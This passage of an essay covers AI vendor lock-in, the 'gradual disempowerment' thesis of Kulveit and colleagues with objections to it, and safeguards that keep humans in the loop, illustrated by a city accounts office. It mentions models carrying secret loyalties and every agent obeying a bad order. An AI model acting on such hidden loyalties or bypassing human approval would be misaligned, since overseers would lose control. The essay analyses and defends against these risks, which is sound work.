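An open standard such as MCP reduces an office's dependence on its AI model supplier more than on its ledger supplier. An office that changes models can keep its MCP connections and written procedures. But the standard can't oblige a ledger's maker to accept a connection, even if the maker, like SAP, belongs to the foundation that looks after MCP.

An organization that can change models is less exposed when a supplier cuts off access to one. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it had sold to the company. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. It lost a popular product but could still offer its users other companies' models.

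Replacing a ledger is much harder, although there is little good evidence on what switching costs. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers changed their main cloud provider each year. Some may have stayed because they were satisfied, and cloud services differ from accounting software, but the low figure suggests that leaving is difficult. Letting other software reach the data can also be expensive. In 2017 an English court found the drinks company Diageo liable for additional fees because people had reached its SAP data through Salesforce. SAP had claimed more than £54 million.

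Law can reduce dependence on a vendor where standards can't. The European Union's Data Act bans charges for switching cloud providers from January 2027, and SAP acknowledges in its policy that legal duties on data portability still apply. But a right to export data helps a customer who wants to leave more than one who wants to stay and have its own agent work in the ledger every day.

### When influence drains away

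People may lose control of an institution without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need people's work, so they eventually fail if they neglect people's basic needs. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

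AI could both remove the dependence and weaken the deliberate steering. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for more than a century. If AI does most of the work, workers will receive a smaller share of income, so they will have less to spend and little to gain from a strike. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes these changes harder to reverse.

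Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this even if few people want it. A firm that insists on careful human oversight may lose business to a faster rival. Firms and workers also have less reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace. For example, an accounts office that stops training junior clerks might have nobody in 15 years who can tell whether its agents' procedures still make sense. The council would go on approving the accounts every spring without breaking any rule, and there would be nobody to remove because nobody had seized control.

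Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, doubts that this could happen if developers learn to make each AI system do what its user wants at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems to look after their interests and warn them if they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that this isn't enough, because the pressure comes from competition between firms and states, not from AI systems that disobey their users. A councillor's AI adviser might warn her that the council is losing control, but she would still have to persuade the other councillors to accept a slower and more expensive administration.

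*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes a different part of the theory. It argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The objection is reasonable, since a society whose institutions had begun to fail its people might also struggle to build data centres and power stations. But people could lose control of an individual institution well before AI progress stopped.

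An older objection from Weber also applies to the argument from insiders' cooperation. He wrote that slaves had little power even though they were indispensable to economies that relied on their labour. To have influence, people who are needed must also be able to organize, refuse, and survive the consequences. Weber's objection is compatible with the claim by Kulveit and colleagues, which is only that dependence limits how badly a society can treat people. But it suggests that this limit can still allow very bad treatment, and that workers need rights as well as jobs to have influence.

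### Keeping people in the way

Most proposals are meant to keep several people or independent systems between an order and its execution. Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against misuse, test their models for secret loyalties and give several parties access to their most advanced systems. They advise governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, which would reduce dependence on any one of them and make it less likely that every agent accepts the same bad order.

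Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as requiring human oversight for critical decisions, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

A single organization can apply the same idea by listing the decisions that always need human approval. The accounts office's list should include large payments and any change to the approval limits, the agents' instructions and permissions, the choice of model, or the rules for keeping the log. The organization could require two people from different departments to agree to each change, so that a captor would need the agreement of both. These changes are rare, so the extra work would be small.

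Human approval protects the office only if the approvers know enough to object and aren't swamped with routine requests. The office could let its agents handle ordinary payments and have an experienced clerk process a random sample by hand each week. The clerk would catch some errors and keep the skills needed to recognize an improper order.

Such precautions cost money, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, firms in competitive markets will be tempted to drop them. A city accounts office has no competitors, so it would find them easier to keep.
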